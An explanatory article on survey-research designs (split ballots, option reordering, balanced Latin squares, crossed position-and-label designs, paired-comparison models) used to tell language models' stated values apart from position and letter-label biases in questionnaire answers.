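# Randomized questionnaire designs for separating model values from response-format artifacts

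## How a questionnaire answer becomes a claim about a model's values

A randomized questionnaire design asks one question in several versions and randomly assigns them to respondents, so that researchers can separate what a respondent favours from the effect of the question's layout. Such designs come from survey research, where the classic example is the split ballot, which gives each version to a random part of the sample. Since about 2023, researchers have also given opinion polls, moral dilemmas and political quizzes to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and have read the answers as evidence of what the models value. Those answers often change when someone reorders the options or changes the letters that label them.

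Researchers ask models about their values because models advise people, screen content and act on users' behalf, and a model with a political lean could pass it on to many readers. Polls also come with a record of how people answered the same questions, which a homemade test lacks. OpinionQA, a widely used collection, contains 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans.

Most of these are closed questions, which list the permitted answers. Open questions let respondents answer in their own words. The choice of format can change people's answers considerably. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 presidential election that asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of five issues, 58% chose it, compared with 35% who named it without a list.

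### From prompt to score

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) borrows an item from a human survey, with the options Favor and Oppose: "Do you generally favor or oppose affirmative action programs for racial minorities?" To put this question to a model, a researcher has to turn it into a text prompt. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the usual template. The question comes first, then each option on its own line with a letter in front (A for Favor, B for Oppose), then "Answer:", so the obvious continuation is a letter.

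At that point the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word). The researcher keeps only the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to "A", 0.15 to "B" and the other 0.25 to tokens that don't answer the question. Rescaling gives "A" a probability of 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. The researcher then replaces the letter with the option it stood for and records the model as 80% in favour.

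Researchers repeat this over a few hundred items and compare the results with the answers of various groups of people to score how closely the model matches each group. Santurkar and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, used these scores to report that base models (models without further training to follow instructions) were most aligned with lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. This claim about whose values the models have is based on the probabilities they assign to a few answer letters.

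Producing each of those probabilities requires many choices. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software package for running questionnaires on models, lets the user vary whether a question appears alone or with others, the order of the options, whether their labels are A/B/C, 1/2/3 or i/ii/iii, whether a scale has a midpoint, and whether "don't know" is an option. Anyone who reports a single number has made all of these choices, whether or not the write-up mentions them.

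### Two ways to read an answer

A single query can return the probabilities of every possible next token, but companies do not always grant access to them. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) noted that Gemini exposed no token probabilities at the time and that ChatGPT exposed only the five most likely. If an answer option such as "B" is not among the five, the researcher has to estimate its probability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave a missing option the smaller of two values: the probability left over after the tokens shown, or the lowest probability shown.

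The alternative is repeated sampling, which means sending the same prompt many times with the model's temperature (its randomness setting) above zero and counting the letters that come back. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with pairs of outcomes, for example receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked the model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They ran each pair in both orders and pooled the counts into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

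For one fixed prompt, a model's token probabilities should roughly match the frequencies of its answers over many identical queries. They differ when the model does not open its reply with an answer letter. An assistant may start with "My answer is", in which case the first-token probabilities mostly describe how it begins a sentence. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities and written answers do not match in models trained to follow instructions.

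*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight readouts, or ways of getting a questionnaire answer from a model. It reversed the options, removed the letters, and used Fleiss's kappa to measure whether each readout still gave the same answers. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the largest models tested, kappa was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the model could output only one of the listed options, and 0.76 when it wrote freely and then classified its own text. The models were predicting the attitudes of described people, so these figures measure the stability of the readouts and are little evidence of what any model favours. They suggest that some of the instability in earlier work comes from the first-token readout.

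Neither method addresses the format of the question itself. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats seven political science studies with models, replayed 493 identical pairwise requests and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. This high repeatability doesn't rule out a format effect, because a model that always chose the first option would score 100%.

### Forced choices, rating scales and free text

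A forced-choice question requires the respondent to pick one of the listed options, none of which is neutral. This draws a preference from a respondent that would otherwise hedge, but the hedge may have been the honest answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models a popular quiz of 62 propositions with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no midpoint. When the prompt listed the options but did not tell the model to pick one, five of the ten models gave at most one usable answer across the whole quiz. Of 100 unusable replies that the researchers read closely, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63 set out arguments for both sides. Newer models may well comply more or less often, but if a model takes a side only when instructed to, its answer is weak evidence that it leans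 that way without the instruction.

On a rating scale, the model gives its degree of agreement with one statement at a time. In free text, it answers without any options, and then somebody, usually another model, has to sort the replies into categories. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small models the same items in multiple-choice, rating-scale and free-text formats. In one item, a girl finds her maths class too easy while a boy is scared of failing, and the question is who is bad at maths. Gemma 12B, a Google model, chose "Undetermined" from the list, strongly disagreed on a five-point scale that the boy is bad at maths, and answered "the boy" in free text.

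Over the full set of items, Mistral 7B was the most gender-biased of the three models in the closed format and the least biased in free text. Some of that reversal may have occurred because the model that coded the free-text replies labeled refusals, hedges and off-target answers all as "unknown", so a lower bias score can mean less bias or just fewer definite answers. With rating scales, the average hid extreme ratings, because those at opposite ends cancelled out to near zero.

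Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem with comparisons of this kind, which is that the formats pose different tasks. On a list, choosing the boy rules out the girl, whereas on rating scales a model can agree with both statements. If a model's list and essay answers disagree, they could therefore both be reasonable answers to different questions. That explanation is much less plausible when a model's answer changes after the options on a list are swapped.

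### Content, place or letter

In the affirmative action item, where the model answered "A" 80% of the time, "favor" was both the first option and the one labeled "A". The 80% fits a model that leans towards affirmative action, but it also fits a model with no leaning that tends to choose the first option or produce the letter "A". Mixtures fit too, such as mild opposition to affirmative action combined with a strong tendency to answer "A". More samples in the same order would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not rule out any of these explanations.

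Position bias is a model's tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. Label bias is a tendency to choose an option because of the letter, number or word that marks it. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* that the two are hard to tell apart because the second option in an ordinary list is always B. They worked with exam-style questions, where bias can be measured against an answer key. Moving every correct answer to A raised the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an open model of the time, from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving every correct answer to D cut it to 41.2%. A value question has no answer key, so a distortion of that size would look like the model's opinion.

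Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give an example from the US census form, which asks for a person's sex. With the answers in the standard order, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, can appear to represent a population with far too many men. Reverse the answers and the surplus is of women. To put a number on the pull, they asked each question under every possible order of the answers, kept the letters in alphabetical order, and computed

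A-bias = P("A") − 1/k,

where P("A") is the average probability of the letter "A" over all those orders and k is the number of options. If a model returns 80% "A" on a two-option question whichever way round the options go, its A-bias is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and Favor and Oppose come out at 50% each. The measure still lumps two things together, because with the letters in their usual order "A" is also always first.

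The size of format effects varies widely in recent models. In *JEV versus LLMs*, about 9% of answers flipped when the order of each pair was reversed, and the average bias towards one position was less than 0.04 on the probability scale. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten frontier models in 23 configurations on moral dilemmas and found at least one measurable format effect in every configuration. The largest apparent yes/no bias was 0.91 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Yes/no answers are harder to interpret because a single token combines the word "yes", its printed position and the verdict of approval.

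In survey research, a response-order effect is a change in answers caused only by the order of the options. Primacy is a tendency to choose options presented early, and recency is a tendency to choose those presented late. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) reports a clear case of primacy. Americans saw a card listing thirteen qualities that a child might have and picked the three most desirable. "Honest" was chosen by 65.7% of respondents when it was third on the card and by 48.4% when it was third from the end. It was the most popular quality on both versions, so the order changed its percentage but not its rank. In telephone surveys, people tend to choose later items instead, according to Pew Research Center. Krosnick and Alwin partly explained such effects by satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable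 answer to save effort.

Models can show a strong recency bias, favouring the answer listed last. In earlier work that Kreutner and colleagues summarise, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first.

### What would count as a value

A workable definition of a value in a model is a tendency to favour some outcomes or principles across equivalent questions, meaning questions that differ only in ways that should not matter. This definition does not require the model to have feelings or beliefs about itself.

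Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) make the same demand in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, where they treat consistency as a necessary condition for having a value. A model that calls euthanasia morally acceptable should do so again when the question is paraphrased or translated, and when it writes an argument instead of picking an option. The large models they tested were about as consistent as the study's 165 human participants, or more so, though less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones. Huang explains that a model cannot coordinate its answers because each query starts with no memory of the others, so agreement across wordings and scales must come from something stable in the model.

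But stable answers do not necessarily reflect a value. Getting the same answer when a test is repeated is the weakest evidence. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had models sort items into ranked piles ten times and found that a model could produce nearly identical sorts every time without reproducing the structure of human values. Agreement across formats is better evidence, but a model might identify an item as part of a questionnaire and give the respectable answer in every version. *GYROval* (2026) describes evidence that points this way. Models' answers to survey items are more consistent with one another than the replies they are likely to write to everyday queries.

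*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) takes its names for the two standards from the branch of economics that surveys people about what they would pay for things. Convergent validity means that different prompts, formats and scoring methods lead to the same conclusion, which reordering and relabelling can test. Criterion validity means that a model's answers match its behavior when it acts. On this standard, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work that found substantial divergence between models' stated preferences and the ones their choices reveal. If a model fails a reordering test on an item, its answer to that item can't be interpreted, and passing is only the first of several requirements for a claim about the model's values.

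Closed questions are also used in model-based judging, where a language model compares or grades outputs, often by choosing the better of two. A judge with a position bias can pick an answer because it came first or last.

Which findings about a model's values or verdicts hold when the order, labels or format changes? And why would changes that preserve a question's meaning affect the answer at all, when a model has no obvious reason to tire as it reads a list?

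## Split-ballot and counterbalanced designs, and what each can identify

Long before language models existed, pollsters varied their questions to separate opinions from the effects of question format. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported an experiment in which a random half of an American sample answered "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half got the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". According to Frankovic's CBS News column *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75% of the first group would not allow such speeches, but only 54% of the second would forbid them.

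An interviewer could have made the random halves by flipping a coin for each respondent. Because chance alone decides who gets which version, the two halves should hold similar views, and a gap between their answers that is too large to be sampling error must come from the difference between the versions.

Such experiments soon became a field of study. *Gauging Public Opinion* (Cantril, 1944) collected studies of polling methods from Princeton University's Office of Public Opinion Research. In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the forbid/allow experiment and reported it, with many others, in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. In one of these experiments, 59.6% of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, but only 43.2% disagreed with the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame.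 The two figures should match if the form of the question has no effect.

Kalton and Schuman (1982) describe the main limit of the method in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*. A split ballot shows whether two versions of a question agree, but usually not which one is better, because there is no outside record of a person's true opinion. The versions may also differ in meaning. "Forbid" is stronger than "not allow", so the two halves of Rugg's sample may have answered slightly different questions. A difference in meaning is harder to defend as an explanation for disagreement when only the order of the options changes, because their wording stays the same.

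### One form per person, every form per model

In most split ballots, each person sees only one form, so comparing the groups gives only the net change between them, as Krosnick (2010) notes in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*. Suppose that reversing the options would move 15 people in 100 from "favor" to "oppose" and another 15 the other way. Both groups would show the same percentages, and the researcher would find no order effect even though 30 people in 100 would have changed their answer.

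Asking each person both versions would expose those changes, but the first question can influence the answer to the second. Respondents may suspect that the researcher is wasting their time, or remember their first answer and stick to it. They may also look for an unintended difference between the questions. Someone asked how satisfied they are with their life, and then how happy they are with it, may assume that the second question is about mood. Krosnick cites evidence that a 20-minute gap is enough to prevent these effects, but doubts that this holds for every topic and prefers to give each person one form.

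If researchers send each form to a model in a separate call, with no memory of the others, earlier forms cannot influence its later answers. The researchers can therefore observe how the same respondent answers the same item under every layout, which is impossible with a person.

An experiment on format has to ask each question in a separate call. Kreutner and colleagues compared three ways of giving models a questionnaire: each question in a fresh context, one after another in a single conversation, or all together in one prompt. When models played American survey respondents, the single prompt used 723 input tokens for 16 questions, compared with 4,288 for fresh contexts. For the study's reference model, it also matched the answers of real subgroups about 8% better. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the single prompt as the default for simulations of this kind, but it is a poor choice for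 an experiment on format because the other questions in the prompt could influence the answer, as they do with people.

### Choosing which orders to run

An item with two options has only two possible orders, so a researcher can run both. With longer lists, the researcher has to choose which orders to run. The table gives the number of forms each design needs per item.

| Design | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options | Main blind spot |
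|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2 | 2 | 2 | Middle positions |
| Random order | any number | any number | any number | Chance imbalance |
| All permutations | 2 | 24 | 3,628,800 | Labels, if they stay in alphabetical order |
| Cyclic rotation | 2 | 4 | 10 | Neighbouring options, and labels |
| Balanced Latin square | 2 | 4 | 10 | Longer sequences, and labels |
| Rotated order crossed with rotated labels | 4 | 16 | 100 | Neighbouring options |

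Reversing the order of the options is easy, and on rating scales it is often the only sensible change, since a scale that runs from "agree" to "strongly disagree" to "neutral" would be confusing. But reversal barely moves the options in the middle. In the 1984 General Social Survey experiment, the seventh of the thirteen qualities on the card was listed seventh in both orders.

Random order means drawing a new order for each call. It works for lists of any length and gives every option the same chance of appearing in each position, but the positions can be unbalanced when there are few calls. With twelve calls on a four-option question, there is about a one in eight chance that at least one option never comes first. Researchers should record the order used in each call so they can correct for any imbalance.

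Running all permutations, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, removes this element of chance. It also puts every option next to every other option equally often. Four options need 24 forms, which is manageable, but ten need more than 3.6 million.

Cyclic rotation moves the first option to the end and repeats until every option has been in every position. For options P, Q, R and S, this gives the orders PQRS, QRSP, RSPQ and SPQR. However, Q comes directly after P in three of these four orders. If P is an extreme proposal that makes Q look moderate, rotation will not reveal this effect.

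A Latin square is a grid in which each option appears once in every row and once in every column. Cyclic rotation is the simplest example, with orders as rows and positions as columns. A balanced Latin square also varies which option comes directly before which. In the orders PQSR, QRPS, RSQP and SPRQ, each option directly follows each of the others exactly once, and the design still needs only four forms.

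*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) used balanced squares to study how 17 models choose between cultural values. Rahman and Salam adapted 2,182 dilemmas from an earlier benchmark and had OpenAI's o3 model write ten possible answers to each, one reflecting the values of each of ten groups of countries, such as Nordic Europe or Confucian Asia. The models chose the Nordic answer 20.2% of the time, twice the 10% expected by chance. Order had some effect. When models chose the Eastern European answer, it was listed first 15.5% of the time and eighth 6.4% of the time. Without position bias, both figures would be near 10%.

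Rahman and Salam call position effects negligible and partly credit the Latin square. The Latin square gives each group of countries the first position equally often, so no group gains an overall advantage, but it does not reduce a model's bias towards the first position. Their finding about Nordic answers is therefore fairly safe from position bias. Conclusions about any single dilemma are much less secure, because each model answered each one about once, in one order. If a model picked the Nordic answer to a question about caring for elderly parents, we cannot tell whether it would have picked the same answer in a different order. To measure a model's stance on individual items, researchers have to vary the order of the answers within each item.

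### What a flip pair can show

A flip pair is two forms of one question that differ in a single format factor. For example, suppose a model choosing between X and Y picks X 90% of the time when X comes first and 40% when X comes second. The simplest summary is the average, 65%.

The other summary uses log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

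log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. Here 90% becomes 2.20 and 40% becomes −0.41. Now assume that the model has a preference s for X, and that an order term b helps whichever option comes first:

X first: s + b = 2.20
X second: s − b = −0.41

The preference, s, is half the sum of the two values, or about 0.90, and the order term, b, is half their difference, or about 1.30. Converting 0.90 back to a probability gives an estimate that the model would choose X 71% of the time if the order term were zero.

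The two summaries differ because equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in probability. From 71%, coming first raises the figure by only 19 points, to 90%, because there is little room left below 100%. Coming second lowers it by 31 points, to 40%, so the average of the two is 65%.

When a model has both a preference and an order effect, the average is closer to 50% than the estimate without the order term. With s = 0.90, the difference is only about 0.2 of a percentage point when b = 0.2, but the average drops to 54% when b = 3. Two models with identical preferences could therefore have averages of 71% and 54%, and the more position-biased model would look more moderate. The average is still the right figure for predicting how often a model will choose X when the order is random. The log-odds estimate is better for comparing the preferences of models with different position biases, if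 its assumptions hold.

A single flip pair can't test those assumptions, because it gives two numbers for two unknowns and the equations always fit perfectly. The equations also break down when the answers are extreme. In a position lock, the model returns the same letter under both orders, so X wins 100% of the time in one position and 0% in the other. The log-odds are then infinite and the preference is undefined, while the average is an uninformative 50%.

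### Comparing many options in pairs

Researchers often want to rank a whole set of outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues did. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams, gives each option a score and treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that one beats the other. In 1977 Davidson and Beaver added an order term, which in sport represents home advantage. In the notation used above, the model is

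log-odds(i beats j) = sᵢ − sⱼ + b if i comes first
log-odds(i beats j) = sᵢ − sⱼ − b if i comes second

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, applies the same idea to chess, where the player with the white pieces moves first. His order parameter is the full gap between the two positions, so it is twice b, or 2.60 in the flip pair above.

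Adding an order term to the log-odds multiplies the first option's odds by a fixed factor, whatever the two options are. A term of 1.30 multiplies them by about 3.7. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) gives this as an advantage over additive versions of the order effect, since the size of the order parameter doesn't depend on the strength of the competitors. Standard software can fit the model, including the package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025).

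In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate order term for each of 21 language models acting as judges, using more than 410,000 verdicts from both orders. They show that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model is generally the wrong model for results averaged over the two orders, because averaging pulls them towards 50%, as in the flip pair, and does so by different amounts for different pairs. Mazeika and colleagues pooled their two orders before estimating preferences, so the same concern applies to their scores, although it matters little if the order effects were small.

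Cai and colleagues also work out when the scores and the order term are identifiable, meaning that no other combination of values would produce the same data. If every question compares a current policy with a reform and lists the current policy first, a preference for current policies would produce the same answers as a preference for first options, and extra calls would not help. Showing even one pair in both orders would separate the two preferences, provided that the comparisons link all the options together.

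The order term can be identifiable even if no pair appears in both orders. If three comparisons list P before Q, Q before R, and R before P, then adding the three log-odds of choosing the first-listed option cancels the scores and leaves 3b, where b is the order term. This works only if the order term is the same for all three pairs, so running both orders is safer when the budget allows it.

### Separating position from label

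A plain swap exchanges the options but leaves the letters in alphabetical order. "A. Favor, B. Oppose" becomes "A. Oppose, B. Favor", which changes both the position and the letter of each option. A crossed design separates the effects of position and letter by using every combination of the two, including lists where B comes above A.

Suppose the model's preference for X is 0.5 in log-odds. Coming first adds 0.8 and coming second subtracts 0.8. The letter A subtracts 0.3 and B adds 0.3. The four forms then give these log-odds for X, with the probabilities in brackets:

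| | X has label A | X has label B |
|---|---|---|
| X comes first | 1.0 (73%) | 1.6 (83%) |
| X comes second | −0.6 (35%) | 0.0 (50%) |

The plain swap uses only two of these cells, "first with A" and "second with B". Half their sum is 0.5, the correct preference. Half their difference is also 0.5, the position effect plus the label effect (0.8 − 0.3). A model with the same preference would give the same two answers if it had a position effect of 0.5 and no label effect, or no position effect and a label effect of 0.5 in favor of A.

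With all four cells, we can separate the effects. The average of the four is the preference, 0.5. The position effect is half the difference between the row averages, (1.3 − (−0.3)) / 2 = 0.8. The label effect is half the difference between the column averages, (0.2 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.3.

The plain swap is good enough for measuring only the model's preference, provided the effects add up. It can mislead anyone who wants to know why the answers move. If the position effect were 0.8 and the label effect −0.8, a plain swap would show no change, and the model would seem robust. Removing the letters or replacing them with bullet points would reveal the bias.

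Crossing every order with every arrangement of labels requires far more forms as the list of options grows. Four options need 24 × 24 = 576 forms. Rotating the order and the labels separately needs only 16 and still gives every option each combination of position and label once.

The question stem can also list the options in a particular order. "Do you favor or oppose" mentions "favor" first even when "oppose" is at the top of the response list. *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings* notes that survey research on option order has largely ignored stem order, and tests both in people. Adding stem order to the design above would raise the number of forms from four to eight.

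### When the effects do not simply add up

The calculations so far assume that the position effect is the same for both labels and for every item. An interaction occurs when the size of one effect depends on another factor.

In the two-option design, the interaction between position and label is the difference between responses to lists with A above B and responses to lists with B above A. A model may answer the second kind less decisively because the order is unusual. If its preference for X were 0.8 with the usual order and 0.2 with the unusual one, the plain swap would give 0.8 and the four-cell average would give 0.5. Neither is obviously the true preference, so a careful researcher would report both.

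The order effect can also vary between options. Glickman criticises the usual models for assuming that it is constant, and lets it rise or fall with the average strength of the two competitors. He expected strong chess players to make better use of the white pieces, but the evidence from 11,802 games with a winner was inconclusive. Rahman and Salam's results suggest that a constant effect may not suit language models. The position effect was largest for Eastern European answers, the least popular group, and smallest for Nordic answers, the most popular group, which did not do best when listed first.

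Neutral answers need a similar check. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model allows for ties, which could represent "no preference". It assumes that adding a neutral option leaves the ratio of support between the two sides unchanged. The evidence from human surveys is mixed. Kalton and Schuman report that Presser and Schuman found no change in the balance between the two sides when a middle option was added, but that this pattern failed in two of three experiments by Kalton and others. A forced choice and a question with a neutral option may therefore imply different preferences even after the researcher has removed the order effect.

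Format effects can also distort comparisons between models. Survey analysts often distrust raw percentages but still compare groups of respondents, assuming that the effect of the question's form cancels out. Schuman and Presser called this the assumption of "form-resistant correlation", and Kalton and Schuman report that it is often reasonable but sometimes fails. For language models, it would require the models to share the same format biases. If one model favours the first option and another favours the last, giving both the same fixed order makes the comparison worse.

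### More items, not just more calls

A human survey samples people to learn about a population. When the respondent is a single model, the sample usually consists of questions. A researcher who tests 20 questions about immigration wants to learn the model's views on immigration in general, or its position bias on political questions in general. The precision of those conclusions depends mainly on the number of questions.

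Order effects vary a lot between questions. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) compared 548 experiments from Gallup's telephone surveys and found that the effects were most common in questions that were hard to understand. Testing one easy question thousands of times therefore would not show whether order affects answers to hard ones.

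Let m be the number of items and n the number of calls per item in each order. The standard error of the average order effect, which measures its uncertainty, is roughly

√[(V₁ + V₂ / n) / m]

where V₁ is the variation in the true effect between items and V₂ is the random noise from a single call in each order. More calls shrink only the second part. Suppose the true effects differ between items by about 20 percentage points (one standard deviation) and each answer is close to a coin toss. Then V₁ = 0.04 and V₂ = 0.5. The results for three designs are:

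| Items | Calls per item in each order | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 400 | 6.7 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 4.5 points |
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 2.1 points |

Making a hundred times as many calls on the same 20 items reduces the error by only a third. Reading the exact token probabilities would remove the noise between calls, but the error would still be about 4.5 points. A researcher who treated the 40,000 calls as independent respondents would report an error of 0.5 points, about a ninth of the correct figure.

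Extra items help only if they are reasonably different. Twenty paraphrases of one question about border policy are closer to one item than to twenty. Testing more models has the same limit, since models from one developer often resemble each other. Rahman and Salam found that models' cultural preferences followed the developer more closely than the developer's country, so 17 models provide fewer than 17 independent cases.

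Repeated calls are still useful as a baseline, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes change them even when the prompt stays the same. In *JEV versus LLMs*, identical requests almost always gave the same winner, so a reader can attribute most of the flips to the order.

### Automating the variations and fixing the plan

The QSTN software from Kreutner and colleagues automates many of these variations. In a test of older models, the share of answers fully robust to reversal ranged from 0% for the smallest Llama model to 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

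QSTN's standard reversal takes a scale that runs from "1: Very important" to "5: Not important" and makes it run from "1: Not important" to "5: Very important". The numbers stay in ascending order, so this is a plain swap, and the robustness figures cannot separate the effect of position from that of the label. Users can define their own labels, but they have to cross them with position themselves.

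Because questionnaires are easy to vary when the respondent is a model, researchers can also more easily pick a convenient result. Three ways of presenting the questionnaire, two orders, three sets of labels, a "don't know" option or none, and a midpoint or none make 72 versions. If the results vary between them, a researcher could find one version in which the model looks left-wing and another in which it looks neutral. Pre-registration limits this because the researcher publishes the items, formats, exclusions and main analysis before collecting the data. The plan should also say how to count refusals and handle position locks, since both choices can change the result.

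Pre-registration is weaker protection here than in a human survey, where collecting the data takes weeks and costs a lot of money. A researcher can run a model on all 72 versions of the questionnaire in an afternoon, then pre-register the one that gave the result they wanted. Publishing the results for every version, along with the exact prompts and model version, is a better safeguard because it lets readers check whether the conclusion depends on the format.

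## The view that survey-derived values are mostly artifacts of the format

If a model picks answers mainly by their letter or position, a score built from those answers describes the questionnaire rather than the model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in a paper first posted in 2023 and published in 2024. They gave 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey. The questions covered basic personal facts such as sex, health insurance and income.

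In the census, people split nearly evenly on some of these questions, such as sex, but mostly give the same answer to others, such as "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. Each base model, however, spread its answers about as evenly on one question as on another. How evenly answers were spread varied much more between models than between questions. We would expect this if the models were hardly using the content of the questions.

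Every model had a substantial bias toward the answer labeled A. Models trained to follow instructions were about as biased as base models. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to choose the same letter regardless of the question.

To remove the bias, the researchers averaged each option's probability over every order. In their worked example, a model answering the birth question gives "A" a probability of 0.82 in one order and 0.80 in the other, although "A" means "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. Taken alone, one order gives an estimate that more than 80% of people gave birth in the past year, and the other gives an estimate below 20%. After rescaling, the average for "Yes" is within about two percentage points of 50%.

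The measure of evenness was normalized entropy:

H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln k

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Equal probabilities give 1, certainty gives 0, and a 90/10 split gives 0.47. After averaging, base models scored close to 1 on every question, whatever their size.

### Why even answers look like moderate ones

Suppose 55% of moderates, 80% of liberals and 20% of conservatives favour a policy. Answering by coin toss would give 50% in favour, which is 5 points from the moderates and 30 points from each of the other groups. Under an alignment score based on distance, the coin would count as having moderate values, solely because moderates are the most evenly divided group.

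The same thing could explain why Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were closest to lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in the same Pew surveys that these were exactly the income, political and religious groups with the most even answers. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the earlier study had described as poorly represented, had the least even answers for their categories. International polls showed the same link between evenness and apparent alignment. This explanation is deflating but good, because it predicts which groups the models will appear closest to without using any information about the models' training data.

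Santurkar and colleagues had also reported that training on human feedback moved models towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups. With the options in their standard order, three of the largest tuned models did depart from the tendency to best match the groups whose answers are most evenly spread across the options. When responses were averaged over option orders, these three looked much like the other models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the reported shift could be another artifact.

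### Letters more than positions

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran another experiment on base models to separate the effect of an answer's letter label from the effect of its position. They randomized labels and positions independently and collected 3,000 responses per question. Label bias and position bias were both statistically significant on most questions, but position bias fell more than label bias as models got larger.

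Small models may favour "A" because it often begins English sentences. The researchers tested this by relabelling the second option "I", which begins sentences even more often, and small models switched to favouring "I". When the researchers instead used letters that are about equally common in English, such as R, S and N, label bias became somewhat less frequent, but position bias grew substantially.

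Telling a model that the options are in random order does not eliminate the bias, and neither does asking it to reason step by step, according to the evidence reviewed in *GYROval*. The review describes reordering the options as the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text.

### Larger models and opinion questions

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked larger models 180 opinion questions for which they also had answers from people in 15 countries. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. In one version of the question "How important is religion in your life?", the scale ran from "1 = Very important" to "4 = Not at all important". The other version reversed the descriptions but kept the numbers in ascending order. They also compared asking for only the number with asking for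 the full text of the option.

All five models' answers changed significantly. Khan and colleagues put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

A model would reach the 0.114 benchmark by moving one step on a four-point scale, or 0.33, in the same direction on about a third of the questions. A step from "rather important" to "very important" is a small change. But the averages for different countries are also close together, so a claim that a model's values are more German than Japanese could depend on which way the scale runs. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found a larger average difference, about 0.20, when it reversed scales for versions of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The position of non-answers can matter too. The three small models tested by Merzlyakova and colleagues generally matched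 human answers less closely when the list of options began with "Refused".

Khan and colleagues also looked for values in decisions. They took cover letters for technology jobs and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in two contrasting tones, for example individualist and collectivist. This gave 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then rated the letters under different conditions:

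- comparing the two letters or rating each one separately
- giving reasons before the rating or giving only the rating
- using a scale with four, five or six points
- playing a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

Of the 24 combinations of dimension and condition, 14 showed a statistically significant effect. The largest effect, 0.770 on a scale from −1 to 1, came from asking for reasons, on the dimension of long-term versus short-term orientation. Asking for reasons had an effect of only 0.015 on attitudes to hierarchy.

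These tests are weaker evidence about format than the reversed scales, because a hiring manager and a job applicant could reasonably want different things from a letter, and a model that has to give reasons may notice something it would otherwise have missed. Changing the number of points on the scale is closer to a pure format change, and its effects were no larger than 0.088, although the researchers used a different measure for comparisons with three versions. Khan and colleagues say their work does not show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid". Their other well-known result, that GPT-4o stopped ranking lives by nationality once it had a neutral option, has more to do with indifference.

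### Forced answers and free text

A year earlier, Röttger and colleagues also compared models' multiple-choice answers to the Political Compass Test, a political quiz, with short essays. They told the models to take a side in both formats. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its essays. Mistral 7B did the same on 23.

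No proposition moved the other way. This looks more like a tendency to agree with statements on a list, or to argue against them in an essay, than like random noise. Either tendency would distort a political score, but researchers could measure and correct for it.

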